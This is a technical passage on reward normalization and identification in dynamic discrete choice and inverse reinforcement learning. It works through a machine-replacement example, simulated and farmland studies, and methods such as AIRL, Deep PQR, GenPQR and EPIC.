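The percentage gain, however, depends on the normalization because the zero point moves, as with the thermometer. For the same owner, the gain is 66% under the true rewards, 186% if keeping yields zero, and 4.7% if replacing yields zero.

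Multiplying all rewards by λ turns Φ into λΦ, so the resulting behaviour is identified but the gain in value is not. If all the owner's rewards doubled, the value of starting with a new machine would rise by 0.49, but the normalized model, which sets the reward for keeping to zero, predicts a fall of 0.51. It omits the reward of 1 for keeping a new machine, and therefore the benefit of doubling that reward.

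A similar distinction holds in static demand models. Gao finds that, in the standard logit model, market shares and changes in consumer surplus measured in money do not depend on the normalization, while welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare do.

### A simulated market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how large these errors can be in a model that economists would use. They simulate their model of a firm that enters and leaves a market, now with demand that is high, medium or low. The true entry cost is 9, the scrap value is 10, the fixed cost is 5.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. They assume that the analyst knows the firm's choice probabilities, variable profits and demand transitions exactly, so there is no sampling error.

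The analyst estimates the model once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero:

| | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 120 | 0 |

Setting the fixed cost to zero amounts to shaping with a potential of −5.5/0.05 = −110 for a firm in the market. This raises the estimated scrap value by 110 and the estimated entry cost by 0.95 × 110 = 104.5.

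The first policy is a fixed subsidy of 0.9 for entry. All three versions of the model give the same predictions for it, to the last printed digit. When demand is low, the probability of entry rises from 73.0% to 80.3%. When demand is medium, the probability that an active firm stays falls from 80.9% to 69.6%, because a firm that leaves can now return more cheaply.

A 10% cut in the entry cost is worth the same 0.9 to the real firm and has the same true effects, but the estimated models now disagree:

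| After a 10% cut in the entry cost | Entry, low demand | Staying, medium demand | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 80.3% | 69.6% | +4.5 to +5.5 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 72.5% | 81.4% | −0.2 to −0.3 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 99.8% | 0.4% | +77 to +90 |

If the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the cut acts as a small tax and every effect has the wrong sign. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the firm seems to save 11.35 each time it enters, so it can make money by repeatedly entering the market and selling its plant.

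Kalouptsidi and colleagues also replace the firm's entry cost of 9 with the entry cost of 6 from a second, more profitable market. The true probability of entry at low demand rises to 91.4%. The estimate is 81.7% when the scrap value is set to zero and practically 100% when the fixed cost is set to zero. The swap lowers the true entry cost by 3, but it lowers the estimated entry cost by 1.1 in the first model and 50.5 in the second, because each market's estimated entry cost also contains part of that market's own scrap value or fixed cost.

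The authors chose the numbers in this simulation, so it cannot tell us how large the errors are in practice.

### Farmland in the United States

The second study in the same paper uses real choices by field owners, who decide each year whether to plant crops. The data combine satellite records of land use with information on farm returns, soils and land sales. They cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and for 132 of those counties they start in 2008. Land use changes slowly. Owners keep about 85% of cropped fields in crops the next year, but return only 1.6% of fields to crops after two years out of crops.

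One part of the reward is proportional to the observed returns from each use of the land, which depend on prices that no single farmer can influence. The other part is a switching cost that depends on how long the field has been out of crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that choices identify the response to returns if returns vary enough across at least three market conditions. The switching costs remain unidentified, and the potentials that are still possible depend only on the field's history.

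They estimate the model in two ways. The first follows Paul Scott's earlier study and sets the switching costs for leaving land out of crops to zero. The second drops these zeros and uses the resale prices of farmland as a measure of its value to the owner. The estimated response to returns is the same in both, by construction. The average switching terms, in dollars per acre, are very different:

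| Choice and field history | Zeros imposed | Resale prices used |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, after crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Crops, after one year out | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Crops, after two or more years out | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| No crops, after crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| No crops, after one year out | 0 | 470 |
| No crops, after two or more years out | 0 | −455 |

A joint test rejects the three zeros. They also imply, implausibly, that resting a field for a year makes it far more expensive to plant. When resale prices are used instead, a year's rest saves about $110 an acre on average, which is more plausible because fallow soil recovers nutrients.

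Kalouptsidi and colleagues then predict the effects of two changes. The first is a lasting 10% rise in crop returns. Both versions of the model give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so the area under crops grows by about 5.7%. Although the rise is a percentage, it works like a fixed amount because the data identify the crop returns it is applied to.

The second change imitates a tax on fertilizer, which farmers need more of if they never rest their fields. It raises the cost of planting crops two years running by 10% of the estimated benefit of a year's rest. The model with zeros predicts more cropland (a reported change of 0.32), and the model with resale prices predicts less (−0.16). In the model with zeros, the estimated benefit of resting a field is negative, so the tax becomes a subsidy. It is unclear whether the reported changes are percentages or proportions, because the paper's table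 labels them percentage changes but its text gives the first as 32%.

The prediction based on resale prices is more believable, though not certain. The confidence intervals for the switching terms are wide, and $110 is a small difference between two imprecise estimates. The method also assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the farmer. The disagreement does not depend on that assumption, since both versions use the same record of choices, yet one predicts more cropland and the other predicts less.

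### Is it a normalization?

These results help settle the dispute over what to call the zero-reward rule. Kang calls it a normalization because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Chou objects that it will bias predictions about policy. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, also call it "not innocuous" in dynamic models.

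The zero-reward rule meets Gao's formal definition of a normalization, so Kang is right to call it one. Gao also proves that such a normalization never changes what can be inferred from the data about a given counterfactual. Yet Gao remarks in the same paper that in dynamic discrete choice, setting the outside option to zero is "famously *not* free".

The two statements are compatible because the theorem is about a fixed question, such as how the owner would respond to a 10% cut in the actual cost of replacement. The data do not determine that response, whether or not the analyst sets a reward to zero. The normalized model does produce a single number, but that number is the response of an owner whose rewards really are the normalized ones. Gao regards such a number as at best a negative finding about identification, to be read with great caution.

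Kang's statement is therefore correct for describing choices and for predicting the effects of fixed subsidies or bans. It is misleading if "preferences" includes how much the owner enjoys a new machine compared with an old one, because setting the reward for keeping a machine to zero assumes that the owner enjoys both equally.

Chou's objection is too broad in the other direction, since setting the reference action's utility to zero does not bias the prediction for a fixed subsidy. Both of Chou's demonstrations, a simulation and a study of married women's employment in Britain, involve changed transitions. Chou's own milder rule, which sets the utility to zero in only one state, changes no predicted choice even if the transitions change, but it does affect predictions about percentage changes in costs. For example, adding 1 to all four of the owner's rewards changes the value of a 10% cut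 in the replacement cost from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.3.

Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki took the most exact position in 2014, in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. As Aguirregabiria and colleagues summarise it, setting one component of profit to zero does not bias predictions of the effect of a known addition to profits, but it can bias predictions about changes in the transitions or the discount factor enough to give them the wrong sign.

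The farmland study adds a practical test of whether someone is using a zero only as a normalization. No record of planting decisions could have contradicted Scott's zeros, because every pattern of choices is consistent with them. Land prices could contradict the zeros only if they were taken as claims about what it costs to leave land out of crops. The fertilizer prediction depended on taking them that way, but the elasticity did not.

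### Several players

A known addition to payoffs is the safest policy in this section, but even its effects can be unidentified when agents respond to one another in a dynamic game. In such a game, several firms choose repeatedly, and each firm's profits and future circumstances depend on what its rivals do. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report this finding, a 2017 result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues.

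Suppose a government pays one of two competing firms a fixed subsidy to stay in a market. If the rival did not react, the analyst could predict the first firm's response from any reward in the class. But the subsidy changes the first firm's behavior, which for the rival is much like a change in its transition probabilities. A shaping term averages the potential over next states using those probabilities, so rewards for the rival that were equivalent before the subsidy may lead to different choices after it. The first firm will then respond to those choices.

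## When the transition law changes

Subsidies, price changes and bans do not alter the machine itself. Suppose instead that the manufacturer makes it sturdier, so that if the owner keeps a new machine, it stays new for another period half the time. This changes the transition probabilities for keeping a new machine, but not the rewards.

Two well-known results on whether a normalized reward can predict the owner's response are both correct. They seem to disagree because they concern different ways of writing the same shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under every transition law, and setting the reference reward to zero is a case of potential shaping. Econometricians have shown that this normalization can make predictions wrong when transitions change.

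### One shaping term written two ways

Ng and colleagues add βΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where s' is the state the agent actually reaches. If the transition matrices change from P_a to P̃_a, the agent reaches different states, so the average of this term changes from βP_aΦ − Φ to βP̃_aΦ − Φ. The new average is a shaping term in the new environment, so it still doesn't affect the agent's choices.

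In a dynamic discrete choice model, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so a shaped reward r(s,a) includes the term βP_aΦ − Φ, which is averaged over next states under the old transition law P_a. If the law changes to P̃_a but the reward is kept fixed, this term differs from the correct shaping term, βP̃_aΦ − Φ, by β(P_a − P̃_a)Φ.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this explanation for deterministic transitions, and *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for the estimation software econirl, gives it for random ones. Fu and colleagues say the problem also arises for shaped rewards that depend on the next state. This claim is too broad, because the 1999 theorem covers exactly those rewards, but their example uses r(s,a) and is correct.

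### The error in the normalized model

Setting the reference reward to zero means shaping with the reference value V^J, so the normalized reward of action a is r_a + βP_aV^J − V^J. To see what it predicts under the new law, we can shape it again with the potential −V^J, this time using P̃_a. This second shaping changes no choice in the new environment, and it leaves

r_a + β(P_a − P̃_a)V^J

The normalized model therefore predicts the behaviour of an agent with this reward instead of r_a. The extra term arises because the normalized model assigns a value of zero, in every state, to taking the reference action for ever. If the new law makes an action lead to states with a higher V^J, the model does not count that part of the improvement.

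The error is zero if V^J is the same in every state. Since r_J = (I − βP_J)V^J, this happens exactly when the reference action's reward is the same in every state, so setting it to zero is wrong only by a constant. The error is also zero if V^J varies but each action leads to the same expected V^J under the new law as under the old one. A nonzero error does no harm if it is a shaping term under the new law, for example a constant across all states and actions.

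Otherwise, the size of the error in any state is at most β times the amount of probability that the new law shifts from some next states to others, times the gap between the highest and lowest values of the reference value V^J. A small change in the law can therefore cause a large error if V^J varies a lot between states.

### A machine that stays new for longer

In the sturdier machine, the transition probabilities for keeping a new machine change from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), with the probability of a new machine first. Nothing else changes. The log-odds of keeping become 3 − 0.45d for a new machine and 4 − 0.9d for an old one, where d is again V(new) − V(old). Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other gives

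0.55d = 1 + log(1 + e^(−(3 − 0.45d))) − log(1 + e^(−(4 − 0.9d)))

The solution is d ≈ 1.847, up from 1.076, because a new machine is worth more if it lasts. The probability of keeping a new machine rises slightly, from 0.884 to 0.897. The probability of keeping an old machine falls from 0.954 to 0.912, so the owner replaces old machines almost twice as often.

Now suppose the analyst has set the reward for replacing to zero. The reference values are −20 for a new machine and −22 for an old one, and the error in the reward for keeping a new machine is

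0.9 × (−0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−22)) = −0.9

The model behaves as if keeping a new machine really yielded 0.1 instead of 1. It predicts keep probabilities of 0.873 and 0.975, so both move in the wrong direction. A dealer who relied on these predictions would expect replacements of old machines to fall by almost half.

Every other reward in the equivalence class gives an error by the same formula, with its own potential in place of V^J:

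| Reward used | Reward for keeping a new machine that the model in effect assumes | Keep probability (new) | Keep probability (old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's actual rewards | 1 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| Keeping yields zero | 0.55 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Replacing yields zero | 0.10 | 0.873 | 0.975 |
| Restrictions of the bus-engine study | 0.10 | 0.873 | 0.975 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | 0.52 | 0.884 | 0.954 |

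With the reward for keeping set to zero, both probabilities move in the right direction, but by less than a tenth of the true amount. A new machine has almost no extra value in this model, so staying new brings little benefit. With the reward for replacing set to zero instead, a new machine appears to be worth less than an old one, and greater durability appears to be a disadvantage.

In the last row, the agent chooses each action with the same probability as before, and it would do so after any other change in the transition law. These rewards make every state worth zero whatever the transitions are.

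Only the difference between the two potentials matters here, and the original choices do not constrain it. By varying this difference, an analyst can make the reward predict any probability between zero and one of keeping a new, sturdier machine, and the reward will still fit the original choices perfectly.

These predictions also assume that the owner knows about the improvement. An owner who still expected new machines to age in one period would keep choosing as before.

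### Keeping the next state in the reward

The analyst who set replacement to zero would have predicted correctly with the other way of writing the shaping term. Starting from the actual reward of 1 for keeping a new machine, the potentials −20 and −22 give two entries:

- if the machine becomes old: 1 + 0.9 × (−22) + 20 = 1.2
- if it stays new: 1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 3

Under the original law, only the first outcome occurs, so the reward is 1.2, as before. For the sturdier machine, the average reward is 2.1. With rewards of 2.1 and 2.2 for keeping and zero for replacing, the soft Bellman equation gives the correct probabilities, 0.897 and 0.912.

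But the analyst cannot learn the 3 from the original data, which contain no new machine that stayed new. Given the normalized reward of 1.2, the missing entry is 1.2 + 0.9 × (V^J(new) − V^J(old)), so the analyst would need the difference in reference value between the two ages, which the zero-reward rule replaced with an assumption.

Assuming that the reward for keeping a machine does not depend on what happens to it next would fill the gap, and this could well be true of the owner's actual reward. If it is, it cannot also be true of the shaped version unless the potential is the same in both states. Applied to the normalized reward, the assumption puts 1.2 in both entries and gives 0.873 and 0.975 again.

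More varied data from the same environment would not solve the problem. If a few of the original machines had stayed new, the owner's choices would have revealed the probability-weighted average of the two entries, and S'-redistribution could still raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any two transition laws, S'-redistribution under the first law can simultaneously set the reward's averages under the second to any chosen numbers, for every state and action where the two laws differ.

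For a given state and action, the redistributed entries must satisfy two linear equations. One fixes their average under the old probabilities, and the other fixes it under the new ones. Because each list of probabilities sums to one, two different lists are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that such data can't guarantee anything about how a reward will perform in a changed environment, such as when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. They note that this conclusion depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Without such rewards, the freedom shrinks to one potential per state, but the table above shows that this is still enough to reverse a prediction.

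### When nothing is known about the reference reward

An analyst might hope that some changes in the law are harmless whatever the reference action really yields. For a policy that leaves the rewards alone, the condition in the previous section becomes

A_a = Ã_a for every action a

where Ã_a is A_a recalculated with the new transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this result to two papers from 2014, one by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki and the other by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang.

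The condition is so restrictive that no change in the two-state machine's transitions satisfies it, however small. A_a = Ã_a requires a single matrix M with I − βP̃_a = (I − βP_a)M for both actions. The rows of M must sum to one, so we can write them as (1 + m, −m) and (−n, 1 + n). Every probability in P̃_a must also be at least zero. This requires m ≥ 0 when a new machine is replaced, n ≥ 0 when an old one is kept, and m + 0.9n ≤ 0 when a new one is kept. All three hold only if m = n = 0, which gives the original law.

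A change in the discount factor raises the same difficulty. If β becomes β̃, the normalized model behaves as if the reward were r_a + (βP_a − β̃P̃_a)V^J. Suppose the owner of the original machine stopped caring about the future (β̃ = 0). The true keep probabilities would rise to 0.953 and 0.982, since the log-odds would be 3 and 4. With the reward for replacing set to zero, the model predicts that they would fall to 0.769 and 0.900. Christopher Conlon considered a similar change in a 2012 study, cited by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, of how the LCD television market would have developed if consumers had been short-sighted.

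Changes to the transition law are common in applied work too. Kalouptsidi and colleagues list studies of how shoppers respond to lasting price changes, how volatile demand affects concrete makers, how the time needed to build ships affects the shipping industry, and how a breakthrough in HIV treatment changes risky behaviour.

### Changes the agent cannot influence

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found an important exception, which covers most of the applied studies that change transitions. It applies when the state has two parts. The agent's actions affect one part, k, such as whether a firm is in the market. They do not affect the other, w, such as the level of demand. The reward must also have a particular form:

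r(a,k,w) = θ_0(a,k) + Z(a,w)θ_1(a,k)

Here Z is a quantity the analyst can measure, such as the firm's variable profit, and θ_1 is the weight the agent gives it. The term θ_0 covers items such as entry costs and scrap values, which can depend on k but not on w.

If Z varies enough, choices identify θ_1 but not θ_0, as in the farmland study, so the analyst still needs a normalization. But any prediction about a change in the transitions of w is identified, and so is the resulting gain or loss in welfare.

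Under this form of the reward, the potentials that remain possible depend only on k. A change in how demand moves does not affect how each action changes k, so each action's expected potential stays the same and the term β(P_a − P̃_a)Φ in the error formula is zero. For instance, an analyst who wrongly sets a constant scrap value to zero can still correctly predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand.

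The exception does not cover changes in the transitions of k, as with the sturdier machine. For such changes, the condition A_a = Ã_a applies again, with both matrices calculated from k alone.

The form of the reward also has to be correct. If the scrap value rises and falls with demand, as it does for ships, the potential depends on w. The model can then mispredict the response to a change in demand, even though the analyst's code sets the same utilities to zero.

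### Rewards meant to work anywhere

Machine-learning researchers have tried to remove the shaping from the reward instead of choosing a potential in advance. The best-known attempt is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Fu and colleagues. They sought a reward that leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every transition law being considered, which they called a disentangled reward.

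The method trains a classifier and an agent against each other. The classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's, and the agent learns to produce transitions that the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert has the form

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

where π is the agent's current policy and f is a function the classifier learns. If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves exactly like the expert and the classifier can only guess. D is then one half everywhere, so f equals log π(a|s).

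If f can be any function of the state and action, the method therefore returns the logarithm of the choice probability, the reward that predicted no response in the table. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, an agent trained on this reward in a changed environment often just copied the expert's old actions.

To avoid it, they split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term with a learned potential h:

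f(s,a,s') = g(s) + βh(s') − h(s)

The hope is that h absorbs all the shaping and leaves g as the true reward. Kang sets out when this works. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and training has succeeded completely. Then f must equal log π(a|s), which is r(s) + βV(s') − V(s). Writing Δ for h − V, we get

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − βΔ(s')

for every possible transition. The left side depends only on s, so Δ must be equal at all the states that can follow s. If two states can follow the same state, call them linked. When chains of such links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g is the true reward plus (1 − β)c. Adding a constant changes no choice under any law, so g can safely be used in a new environment.

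Fu and colleagues call this linking condition decomposability. They also state a converse, that a reward which works under every law must depend only on the state, as the true reward does. This is true for rewards of the form r(s,a), because under a law where two actions lead to the same next state, any difference between their rewards would favour one of them, though the true reward favours neither. The converse is false for rewards that depend on the next state, because r(s) + βΦ(s') − Φ(s) also works under every law.

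In two experiments, the state-only reward worked better than the alternatives after the transition law changed. In the first, a point had to cross a maze whose wall moved between training and testing. Only the method with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the alternatives led the agent along the old path, now blocked. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run and then had two of its legs disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl on the other two and scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the original robot. This was still far below the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

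### The conditions in practice

Data can contradict the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. For the owner of the original machine, the log-odds of keeping it are 2.03 and 3.03 at the two ages. If both actions yielded the same reward in each state, they would differ only in their future consequences, and the log-odds would be the same at both ages. The assumption can also hurt plain imitation. On a standard task with a simulated running cheetah, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

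When transitions are random, f depends on which next state occurs but log π(a|s) does not, so the two may be unable to match. Kang discusses a 2024 variant of the method that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned transition model. This removes the mismatch, but to fit the data, Δ then needs only to have the same expected value for every action, and decomposability no longer makes Δ constant.

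Suppose a machine's rewards depend only on its age and the season, and the season changes at random. The owner can reach every combination of age and season in one step from any state, so all the states are linked. Yet adding 5 to the reward for every action in winter changes no choice, and the method could include the extra 5 in g. This mistake would matter if the owner could move the business to another climate. Fu and colleagues' theorem does not exclude random transitions, so this example contradicts it as stated.

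The remaining conditions can also fail. If the links don't connect all the states, each connected group can have its own constant, and if training stops before the classifier can only guess, f need not equal log π(a|s). Kang notes that an analyst can fix the reward of an anchor action instead of making the state-only assumption. This brings back the econometric normalization and its error formula.

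Several later studies found that the method transferred poorly. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) attributes this to the learning algorithms used in training rather than the method's design. It proposes replacing decomposability with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions. The paper shows that large random matrices almost always satisfy this requirement.

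This condition cannot be sufficient, because averaging over actions discards the comparison between actions that the data provide. Suppose every action had the same transition probabilities. An agent with a state-only reward would be indifferent between them, so we could infer nothing about the reward from its choices, but P − I could still have the required rank. Zhang and colleagues report much better transfer when they use one type of algorithm to infer the reward and another to train the agent in the new environment. Better training can bring the method closer to its ideal outcome, but it cannot distinguish between two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

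Other recent papers study how far a reward inferred in one environment can be trusted in another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the angles between the sets of shaping changes that two transition laws allow. One angle is always zero, since every law allows a constant shift, and the others are small when the laws are close. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from the result that a reward inferred under one law transfers only to laws under which behaviour reveals sufficiently similar aspects of the reward.

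The second angle is only about 12 degrees for the original and sturdier machines. The normalized model still got both directions wrong, because the error depends on the size of the potential as well as the distance between the transition laws.

Better statistical methods do not remove this error either. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of carrying a reward into an environment with a different transition law or discount factor. One estimates the reward first and then solves the new environment. The other does both together, which makes the answer less sensitive to small errors in the reward estimate. Both need a normalization to define the transferred reward, and with unlimited data both converge to the same answer. If an analyst of the sturdier machine set the reward for replacing to zero, both would converge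 to 0.873 and 0.975.

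## Other rules for picking one reward

Setting one action's reward to zero is one way to normalize a reward, but any rule that only one potential can satisfy will also pick one reward from each equivalence class. Some of these rules don't single out an action.

### Fixing an average

Van der Laan and colleagues describe a family that contains most of the rules in use. The analyst chooses a policy ν, which need not resemble the agent's own, and fixes the average reward under it in every state:

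Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The analyst also specifies the function g, often as zero. If ν always takes action J, this is the reference-action rule. If ν gives every action the same probability and g is zero, this is the sum-to-zero rule, which requires the rewards in each state to add up to zero.

To find the potential that such a rule selects, write r_ν for the vector of average rewards under ν and P_ν for the transition matrix of someone who follows ν. Shaping changes r_ν to r_ν + βP_νΦ − Φ. This is zero when

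Φ = (I − βP_ν)^(-1) r_ν = V^ν

which is the value of following ν for ever, without the shocks. The inverse exists for every ν, so the rule always selects exactly one reward. The normalized reward is again an advantage, as it was for the reference action, but now over the policy ν. If g is not zero, the potential is V^ν minus the discounted total of g along the same path.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a finite horizon, that shaping terms are exactly the rewards that give every action zero advantage under every policy. Under any given policy, the advantage of a sum of rewards is the sum of their advantages, so taking the advantage of a reward always removes any shaping term added to it.

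The shaping for the sum-to-zero rule uses the values of an owner who tosses a coin each period to decide whether to keep the machine. The average reward is −0.5 with a new machine and −2 with an old one, and the next machine is equally likely to be new or old. The owner's values are therefore −11.75 with a new machine and −13.25 with an old one. Shaping with these values changes the reward for keeping a new machine to 1 + 0.9 × (−13.25) + 11.75 = 0.825, and the reward for replacing it to −0.825. For an old machine, the rewards become 1.325 and −1.325.

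The analyst doesn't know the true rewards but can start from any reward that fits the choices. Van der Laan and colleagues start from the logarithm of the choice probability. Under those rewards the coin-tosser's values are −13.298 and −13.722, and −0.123 + 0.9 × (−13.722) + 13.298 is 0.825 again. The analyst can therefore switch from one normalization to another without re-estimating the owner's behaviour.

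The log-probability reward is also a normalization, because it sets the soft value V to zero in every state. It fits the averaging formula if ν is the owner's policy and g is minus the entropy of that policy, which is −0.36 in one state and −0.19 in the other. The entropy is also the average gain from the shocks, so an owner with these rewards would have an average loss equal to that gain.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, even if these numbers are not the true rewards, they give the right difference in value between any two policies, such as always keeping and always replacing, as long as the transition law and the discount factor stay the same.

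### What the numbers would mean

| Rule | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old | V(new) − V(old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the owner's actual rewards) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 1.08 |
| Keeping yields zero | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | −3.1 | 0.08 |
| Replacing yields zero | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.825 | 1.325 | −0.825 | −1.325 | −0.42 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −0.123 | −0.047 | −2.155 | −3.079 | 0 |

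All five rows fit the same choices, but they describe very different owners. If keeping yields zero, the owner gains nothing from running a machine of either age, and a new one is worth slightly more only because it is cheaper to trade in. If replacing yields zero, the dealer replaces any machine for free, and the owner would rather run an old machine than a new one.

The sum-to-zero rule assumes that, at each age, replacing the machine costs exactly as much as keeping it brings in, so someone who chose between them by tossing a coin would break even on average. It is hard to see why this would be true of anyone. The rule treats all actions alike, which helps when none of them is an obvious "do nothing", but it still makes an assumption about how the states compare.

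Under the log-probability rewards, every decision gives the owner a negative reward, and the rarest decisions give the lowest rewards. The owner values a new machine no more than an old one.

The sum-to-zero rewards give wrong predictions for the sturdier machine of the previous section, even though the rule treats all actions alike. They predict that the probability of keeping a new machine falls from 0.884 to 0.879 and that the probability of keeping an old one rises from 0.954 to 0.965, when the first should rise and the second should fall.

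A zero-average rule gives the right rewards, up to a constant, exactly when the true average reward under ν is the same in every state. In the machine example, one policy that meets this condition is to keep a new machine two times out of three and always keep an old one. The average is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 when the machine is new and 0 when it is old. The rule then returns the owner's actual rewards, but only someone who already knew those rewards could have chosen this ν.

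### Learning rewards from an anchor

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) brought the econometric rule into machine learning, for problems too large for matrices to be practical. The method is named for the policy, Q-function and reward, which it estimates in that order. It requires an anchor action, typically doing nothing, whose reward the analyst knows in every state.

A neural network first learns the choice probabilities, for which Geng and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning but ignore the reward it produces. Another network learns the value of the anchor action by repeating the update

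Q(s,J) ← r(s,J) + βE[Q(s',J) − log π(J|s') | s,J]

The expression in brackets is V(s'), so this is the linear equation for V from the section on reference actions, and it is solved here by repeated regression. The remaining steps are the same as in that section, except that a final network estimates the discounted future value.

Geng and colleagues applied it to 11 American airlines choosing which of 1,770 city-to-city markets to serve, and set the reward for staying out to zero. That is reasonable for an airline that has never flown a route. But the state also records whether the airline already flies it, and for an airline that does, a zero reward means that it neither earns money from selling assets nor pays closing costs when it leaves. The same assumption of zero scrap value distorted the entry costs in Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulated market.

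*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces GenPQR, which extends the method to the whole family of average-reward rules. A classifier estimates log π, and repeated regression finds the Q-function of ν for the reward log π − g. The normalized reward is this Q-function minus its average under ν, plus g.

Even with the same anchor, GenPQR uses the data better because it learns the anchor's value from every period, while Deep PQR learns it only from periods in which the agent took the anchor action. In simulations with 200 recorded trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose to 40 for the same amount of data, Deep PQR's error went above 4 and GenPQR's stayed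 below 0.5.

The choice of ν also affects accuracy. The paper's error bound contains the square root of the largest ratio between ν's probability of an action and the agent's. In the machine example, this square root is 1.1 if ν always keeps the machine, 3.3 if ν tosses a coin, and 4.7 if ν always replaces it.

In all these simulations the anchor's true reward was zero, so they measure only statistical error. Assuming the wrong anchor reward causes an error that more data cannot reduce. If the assumed reward is off by at most e in each state, the inferred reward of another action can be off by as much as e(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19e when β is 0.9. The error can be this large when the anchor action leaves the agent in the same state, because the same mistake then repeats every period.

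Geng and colleagues tested Deep PQR with a wrong anchor. They generated choices from a reward that they describe as depending only on the state, although the printed formula contains the action. They then picked an action at random and set its reward to zero. Deep PQR recovered the reward less accurately than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning did.

A little algebra shows what happens in such a case. If every action yields r(s), then r(s) − V^J(s) equals −βP_JV^J, and the normalized reward of action a is

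β(P_a − P_J)V^J

The method has turned a preference for certain states into a preference for the actions that lead to them. Suppose a second owner gets 1 from having a new machine and 0 from having an old one, whatever the owner then does with it. With keeping as the anchor, V^J is 1 for a new machine and 0 for an old one, so the inferred reward is 0 for keeping and 0.9 for replacing, at either age. The analyst would report that this owner likes the act of replacing the machine.

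### Comparing rewards without choosing one

Researchers often test reward-learning methods on problems where they know the true reward, so they need to measure how far the learned reward is from it. They can't simply subtract one from the other, because two rewards that differ only by shaping can have very different values. Training an agent on the learned reward and watching its behavior is slow and can hide errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that learns to rank C above B but still ranks A first will go to A, so nobody will notice the mistake until A is unavailable.

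Their measure, EPIC, first puts both rewards into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ by shaping. It draws states and actions at random from fixed distributions. Let m(s) be the average reward for a random action in state s followed by a random next state, and let M be the average of m over random states. The canonical form is

R(s,a,s') + βm(s') − m(s) − βM

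Shaping that lowers R(s,a,s') by Φ(s) also lowers m(s) by Φ(s), so the two changes cancel. The next-state terms cancel in the same way. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1.

The canonical form applies the zero-average rule in an imaginary environment where every action leads to a random state. The value of choosing actions at random there is m(s) + βM/(1 − β), and shaping with this potential gives exactly the canonical form. For the machine, with all probabilities equal, the canonical rewards for the four possible transitions are the sum-to-zero rewards, because choosing actions by coin toss does make the next machine equally likely to be new or old.

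Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the true transition law out of EPIC so that the distance would stay meaningful if the law changed. EPIC can therefore give a nonzero distance between rewards that fit the same choices. The owner's actual rewards and the version with replacing at zero agree on the four possible transitions but not on the four impossible ones. In one impossible transition, a new machine stays new when kept, and the canonical rewards are 2.175 and 0.375. The EPIC distance over all eight transitions, weighted equally, is 0.31.

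That is useful if someone may build a sturdier machine, but it depends on rewards for events that never occurred in the data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards in situations they were not trained on, where their values are inaccurate. It proposes a canonical form that uses the actual transitions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the actual transitions and remove S'-redistribution as well as shaping. One of their canonical forms replaces R(s,a,s') with

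E[R(s,a,s') + βV^ν(s') − V^ν(s) | s,a]

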